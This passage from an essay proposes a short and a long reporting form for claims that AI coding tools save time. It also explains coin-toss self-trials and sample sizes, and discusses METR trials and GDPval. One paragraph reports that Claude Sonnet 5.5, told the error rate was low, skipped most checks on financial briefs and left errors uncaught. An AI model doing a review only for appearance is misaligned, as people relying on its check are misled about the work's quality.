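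The closest existing proposal is the ten-item checklist in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) for claims that AI saves time. Lijo wrote it for studies with a comparison group. Several items cover statistical methods or independent checks of the finished work, which a programmer describing what they did last week can't supply. No item covers the model's version or the writer's reasons for publishing.

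### The short form

The example answers come from an invented programmer who did some tasks with a coding agent and some without.

| Field | Wording | Example answer | Conflict it would help resolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | How well did you know this work, and how long have you used this tool? | Nine years of Python, three on this billing system. Six months of daily use of coding agents. | Developers took longer with AI on code they knew well, while freelancers writing a toy program took less time |
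| Tasks | What were the tasks, how did you choose them, and what did you leave out? Would you have done them without AI? | All the bug fixes on my October list that I expected to take under three hours, except two urgent ones. I'd have done them anyway. | Workers reported a threefold gain in speed but at most a twofold gain in value |
| Tool | Which tool and exact model, when, and how many agents at once? | Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, October 2026, one agent. | A 2026 headline reported a slowdown measured with early-2025 tools, while later trials hinted at savings |
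| Comparator | What are you comparing it with? | Other tasks on the same list, which I did without generative AI. | Claude Fable 5 was 1.8 times as fast as an older model, which says nothing about its speed against no AI |
| Outcome | What changed, in what unit, and in which direction? | My working hours per task: 30% less with AI. | Engineers merged eight times as much code, while other developers spent 19% more hours per task |
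| Measurement | Did you time it, count it or estimate it? | I used a timer. | The same developers took 19% longer by measurement and 20% less time by their own estimate |
| Time counted | Does the figure include checking, correcting, waiting and other people's time? | It includes checking and corrections, but not my reviewer's time or waiting while I did something else. | One job can take an hour by the clock and 20 minutes of attention |
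| Quality | Did you finish the work, was it as good as without AI, and who checked? | A colleague approved all of it. We later undid one of the AI changes. | Firms produced much more code but not clearly more finished software |
| Cases | How many tasks or people, how much did the results vary, and what failed? | 12 tasks with AI and 12 without. 95% interval: 59% less time to 19% more. One AI attempt failed, and its time counts. | One developer had a task that ran eight times over its estimate and another that took a third of it |
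| Interest | Why are you reporting this, and who paid? | My team is deciding whether to renew its licences. We paid for them. | A vendor's survey found large weekly savings at a time when an independent one found little use |

The programmer could fit most of this into a short post:

> In October 2026 I made 24 bug fixes in a system I know well, tossing a coin for each to decide whether to use Claude Code (Opus 5.5). The 12 I did with it took 30% less of my time than the 12 I did by hand, including checking and corrections. With so few tasks, the true figure could be anywhere from 59% less to 19% more. We later undid one of the AI changes. My team is deciding whether to keep paying for Claude Code.

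These details should go next to the figure, not behind a link, because people often share a number or a chart on its own. METR expected this when it published its 2025 trial, so it put the developers' experience, the size of the projects, and the number of developers and tasks in the title and subtitle of its main chart.

Ten questions are a nuisance for someone who only wants to share a good day with AI, and such lists tend to grow. TRIPOD-LLM, a guideline for medical prediction studies that involve language models, has 19 main items and 50 subitems, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). Many participants in METR's 2026 survey complained of fatigue, even though METR paid most of them. So "I didn't record that" has to be an acceptable answer to any question, because it takes only a few seconds to write and readers learn more from it than from a made-up number.

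A writer who will answer only three questions should choose the ones about tasks, comparator and measurement. Readers can often guess the tool from the date of the post, but not whether the writer timed the work or reported only the task that went best that month.

### Answers that need care

Few people are now willing to work without AI, so the comparator is often something other than unaided work. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests comparing people who use a new model with people who use the previous one, or with the AI working alone. It also suggests estimating how long a job would have taken an unaided engineer in 2022, such as 80 hours for a basic JavaScript interpreter, and then timing someone doing it with current tools. These comparisons give different numbers. In the last one, the unaided time is a guess, so the writer should state which time they measured and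 which they estimated.

Studies also have to name the average they use. When Lijo reanalysed the data from METR's first trial, the slowdown was 19% as an average of percentage changes and 24% as a change in total hours, both adjusted for how long developers had expected the tasks to take. Times varied more when developers could use AI, and a few very long tasks add more to total hours than to an average percentage. An employer who pays by the hour would want the change in total hours.

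The choice of what to count as time can matter far more. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that leading models could complete the tasks in GDPval, its test of professional work, roughly 100 times faster than experts. But as Lijo points out, the GDPval paper reports a speed factor for GPT-5 of only 1.12 to 1.39 after counting the time for an expert to review each result and redo the bad ones. On average, an expert took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a result, while the model took about 4.5 minutes to produce one. Even if no result had needed redoing, the speed factor could not have exceeded 404 ÷ (4.5 + 109), or about 3.6.

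People can also save time by letting mistakes through. Lijo discusses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, first published in 2023, in which consultants did a task chosen because GPT-4 was bad at it. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were right. Reporting only the 30% reduction in time would be accurate but very misleading.

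For such cases, Lijo divides the time saved by the increase in errors to get a break-even time for finding and fixing a wrong answer. Here that is 11.5 minutes ÷ 0.245, or about 47 minutes. If it takes longer than that, the consultants were better off without AI. Most people who write posts don't know their error rate but do know whether anybody checked the work.

Reports should also state whether a person did the checking. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check 40 short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. The model caught every mistake when Lijo gave it the true error rate, but when told the rate was 3%, it skipped most of the checks, and 9 of the 40 briefs still had a wrong figure. The test covered one model and one kind of task, but it shows that "an AI reviewed the code" may mean very little.

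### A longer form for studies

Researchers can reasonably give more detail than someone writing a post. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), which proposes reporting rules for claims that AI systems improve themselves, separates items that always apply from those that apply only in some cases, and the longer form here does the same. A study would answer the ten short questions and add the following.

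| Field | Always add | Add when relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Person | How many people the researchers invited, how many declined or dropped out, and what they were paid | Results by level of experience, if the researchers planned this in advance |
| Tasks | How many tasks people withheld or didn't finish | The share they would have skipped without AI, if they chose their own tasks |
| Tool | Settings, standing instructions and any updates during the study | The cost of running the model, if people used it heavily |
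| Comparator | Which AI tools the comparison group really used | Earlier results for both groups, if chance didn't decide who got the tool |
| Outcome | The main outcome, when the researchers chose it, and which average they used | The formula, if they convert time or code into value |
| Measurement | The exact survey question or timing method | How well estimates matched recorded times, if the study has both |
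| Time counted | Separate totals for working, waiting, checking and repairing | Colleagues' time, if they reviewed the work |
| Quality | The same check for both groups, by someone who doesn't know which work involved AI | The break-even cost of an error, if AI was faster but less accurate |
| Cases | The interval, how the researchers calculated it, and the smallest effect they could reliably detect | How many subgroups they tested |
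| Interest | The funder's role, and where to find the plan and data | What a company removed, and which conclusions depend on it |

Many of these items come from existing guidelines. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI's chemical and biological risks, provisionally recommends stating what an experiment is too small to show. It also warns that people in a comparison group may come across AI through ordinary web searches.

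Kelly and colleagues supply a useful check on the finished report. They offer a template sentence and suggest that a claim which can't fit it probably goes beyond the evidence. Filled in for METR's first trial, it would read roughly as follows:

> Between February and June 2025, allowing 16 experienced open-source developers to use AI on their own projects increased their time per task by an estimated 19% (2% to 39%), compared with forbidding it. Applying this result to other developers, projects or later tools requires more evidence.

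Kelly and colleagues also argue against shortening their guidelines, because each guideline protects against a different problem. A fair comparison of the wrong outcome, for example, is still useless. This argument is a good reason not to add the answers up into a score, but a weaker reason to reject a short form for posts, since someone who finds ten questions tiresome won't answer 33.

### Two claims filled in

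The table applies the short form to the jsdom maintainer's essay and to a post that reads only "AI makes me 3x faster". The post leaves nearly every field blank, so the last column lists the consequence of each blank.

| Field | The jsdom maintainer's essay | What readers of "3x faster" can't conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Person | In charge of the project since 2012; little experience with coding agents | Whether an expert or a beginner should expect the same |
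| Tasks | 19 tasks from the backlog, each expected to take two hours or less. Tasks left out: not stated | Whether the gain covers a normal week or one good afternoon |
| Tool | Mostly Cursor's agent mode with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro or an automatic choice; March and April 2025; one task at a time | Whether the claim applies to current tools |
| Comparator | The maintainer's other tasks, without AI, assigned at random | Whether the gain is over no AI or over last year's model |
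| Outcome | No figure for these 19 tasks, only the 19% average for all 16 developers | Whether the person took a third of the time or wrote three times as much code |
| Measurement | Screen recordings | Whether anybody timed anything |
| Time counted | Time on the recordings. Later corrections: not stated | Whether a colleague now spends the saved time on reviews |
| Quality | At least one pull request per task, with links to the code | Whether the work was any good |
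| Cases | 9 tasks with AI and 10 without; examples that ran over and under the estimates, but no averages | Whether 3 is typical or the best of many attempts |
| Interest | METR paid $150 an hour; written to give more detail on a surprising result | Whether the writer sells AI tools or training |

The essay is much more informative than most posts, but the maintainer never gives an average for the tasks done with AI or for those done without it. Readers can learn a lot about how the tools failed, but they can't conclude that AI slowed this developer down. They could easily miss this because the essay opens with the 19% figure for the whole trial.

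Because the short post leaves fields blank, its "3x" could mean gains of very different sizes. If the writer is three times as fast at work that used to take four hours of a 40-hour week, AI saves them two hours and forty minutes a week. If "3x" refers to lines of code, a researcher who used to spend half their time coding would get only about 1.7 (√3) times as much research done under the simplest of Kwa's formulas. And if the writer is comparing a new model with an old one that had already doubled their speed, they are now six times as fast as they would be without AI.

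Some fields will be blank because the answer is confidential. Reuel and colleagues ask in their reporting checklist whether every field has an answer and, if not, whether the report explains why. The short form should do the same, so that readers can distinguish "confidential" from "not recorded" and "doesn't apply". A company can often give a rough answer instead, such as "a codebase of over a million lines". Anthropic could probably have published the wording of its staff survey in April 2026 without giving away any secrets. Readers should treat a confidential answer as unknown, however good the reason for withholding it.

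### Tossing a coin for each task

Anyone who does many small tasks can replace a guess about AI with a measurement. The method is a simple version of METR's trials:

1. Write down the task, what will count as finished, and how long it would take by hand.
2. Toss a coin. Heads allows AI and tails forbids it. Then do the task, even if the result is annoying.
3. Record the working time until the task is finished, including checks and later corrections. Record waiting separately. If an attempt with AI fails, finish by hand and count all of the time as time with AI.
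4. Stop after a number of tasks chosen at the start, not when the result looks good.
5. Divide each task's actual time by its estimate and take the natural logarithm. Average these for the tasks with AI and for the tasks without it, and subtract the second average from the first. If the difference is *d*, the time change is e^d − 1.

The time estimate has to come before the coin toss that decides whether AI is allowed, because someone who knows that AI is allowed may estimate differently. Dividing by the estimate makes the result depend less on which group happened to get the long tasks.

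The number of tasks needed for each side of the coin is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ (ln r)²

where *r* is the time with AI divided by the time without it, and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms. The 1.96 comes from testing at the usual 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is really there.

Suppose σ is 0.8, so that about two-thirds of tasks take between 0.45 and 2.2 times as long as a typical one. Detecting a 20% time saving (*r* = 0.8) then requires an *n* of about 200 tasks on each side, or 400 in all. Detecting a threefold speed factor (*r* = 1/3) requires only about nine on each side.

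The standard deviation of 0.8 is an assumption, and adjusting for good estimates can reduce it. Lijo calculated that in METR's first trial, the standard deviation after adjusting for developers' forecasts was 0.60 for tasks without AI and 0.66 for tasks with it. The last column below uses a value between the two.

| True effect of AI | Tasks per side if σ = 0.8 | Tasks per side if σ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
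| 10% less time | 900 | 560 |
| 20% less time | 200 | 125 |
| Half the time | 21 | 13 |
| A third of the time | 9 | 6 |

These numbers are based on the assumptions that the logarithms follow a bell curve with the same spread on both sides, the coin splits the tasks about evenly, one task doesn't affect the next, and the person finishes everything on the list. The formula slightly underestimates the number of tasks needed when samples are small, so ten tasks per side would be safer than nine.

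"Detecting" an effect only means showing that it isn't zero. If someone does nine tasks with AI and nine without, with σ at 0.8, and measures a speed factor of 3, the 95% interval runs from about 1.3 to 6.7. They have good evidence that AI helped, but not that it tripled their speed.

### Two programmers who tried it

A programmer named Judge, with about 25 years of experience, ran such a trial for six weeks. *Where's the Shovelware?* (2025) reports a median slowdown of 21%, which chance could easily explain. Kling's *AI and Software Productivity* quotes Judge's estimate that it would take another four months of data to show whether AI was helping or hurting. But Judge could already rule out a doubling of speed, which is what the table would lead one to expect.

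*Agentic coding* (2026) describes a longer trial by another programmer, with 52 tasks between October 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 27 were randomly assigned to an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash and 25 to mostly manual work. Tasks with the agent took an average of 1.343 times as long as estimated, and the others 1.083 times, using the kind of average described in step 5. The ratio of the two averages is 1.24, which means tasks took 24% longer with AI, relative to their estimates.

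The three decimal places make this result look far more exact than it is. Judging by the spread in the published figures, the 95% interval runs from about 14% less time to 79% more. The programmer titled the post "No effect on my development speed" but wrote in the summary that the agent takes longer, and the data are compatible with both. Any form that asks for numbers risks this kind of false precision. The best protection is to round the figure and put the interval or the number of tasks next to it.

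Even so, this post is a good example for others. It names the model, explains the coin toss, and gives the full table of results. Readers can see that the manual tasks are 1% over their estimates in the text but 8% over in the table. They can also see that the result is about a small, fast model from 2025.

### When the coin toss doesn't work

AI models change quickly, so one person's trial is useful mainly for checking large claims, which are also the ones people most often repeat. At ten tasks a week, a programmer can test a claimed threefold gain in about two weeks. Testing for a 20% saving would take 40 weeks, and by then the model would probably be out of date.

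Twenty colleagues could do the same 400 tasks in two weeks. If AI helps some of them more than others, they would need somewhat more than 400 tasks and would have to account for those differences in the analysis. Lijo simulated trials in which 16 workers did 15 tasks each. When the analysis ignored who had done which task, its "95%" intervals contained the true effect only 88% of the time.

Tossing a coin won't stop people from withholding tasks they don't want to do without AI, as developers did in METR's second trial. But giving up AI for ten small tasks is much easier than giving it up for half of one's work over several months, so this should happen less in a short trial. Someone who refuses even that can toss the coin to choose between a newer and an older model, as long as they report the older one as the comparator.

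Running several agents at once makes it harder to time each task, because the tasks overlap. The programmer could instead toss the coin once per day rather than once per task, and count what they finish. They would need a fair way to compare a day of small fixes with a day spent on one large feature, and many more weeks to collect enough data.

A coin toss also can't measure the value of tasks that people do only because AI has made them easy. For this reason, METR (2026) treats such tasks separately, and the short form includes a question about whether the writer would have done the work without AI.

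### Keeping the answers honest

A writer can fill in all ten fields dishonestly, or use them to make careless work look rigorous. Three features of the form should make this somewhat harder. The fields cover only facts that someone else could check, such as dates, counts and versions, and not whether the method was sound. Completing the form earns no score or badge. Writers can support most answers with a link to the code, the log or the list of tasks.

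Scores can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. In April 2026, Lijo proposed a benchmark with a score for time saved that took the AI's reliability into account. Lijo later withdrew it, partly because the score counted the time spent redoing failed work twice. This would have undervalued tools that made more mistakes, but the plain times and error counts would still have been usable.

Companies face at least some outside pressure over their claims. Microsoft once stated on its website that 67% to 75% of users said they were more productive with Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office software. In June 2025, the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body for US advertising, found that the study behind this claim showed only perceived productivity and was a poor fit for an objective claim. According to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds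 Certain Microsoft Copilot Claims Supported* (2025), the division recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis. Microsoft disagreed with parts of the decision but said it would follow the recommendations. In effect, the division asked Microsoft to fill in the measurement field. This kind of review doesn't help with a programmer's post, because it applies only to advertising.

The fields will also go out of date. "How many agents at once?" would have made little sense in 2022, and may be unanswerable once agents routinely start other agents. The form therefore needs a version number, a date, and someone to maintain it. Baltes and colleagues keep their guidelines online so that others can propose changes.

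### How to test the form

The easiest way to test the short form is to have two people fill it in independently from the same 50 posts. If they often disagree about a post's comparator, the wording of that field is bad. The completed forms would also show which fields people already report and which they almost never do.

In a second test, researchers could randomly assign readers to see pairs of real claims with or without completed forms, and ask them whether the two claims in each pair contradict each other. Experts would agree on the right answers beforehand. If 40% of readers judged a typical pair correctly without the forms and 60% did with them, about 100 readers per group would be enough to detect the difference. Researchers could then test the form with one field missing at a time, and drop any field whose absence doesn't change readers' judgements.

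It would also be worth checking whether claims with certain fields blank report larger gains. Medical researchers learned this way that trials with unclear allocation concealment tend to report exaggerated effects. If claims that omit the tasks field, for example, showed a similar pattern, readers would have a reason to discount them. That wouldn't prove that the omission caused the exaggeration, since enthusiastic people may both exaggerate and write shorter posts.

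The most important test is how the form affects the people who write reports. A company could ask a random half of its staff to use the form when they report on AI tools, then compare the two halves on how long reports take to write, how many people write one, and how accurate the reports are when checked against the company's logs. If the form mainly discouraged people with modest or negative results, while enthusiasts kept posting, the remaining reports would be more complete but, taken together, more misleading than before.
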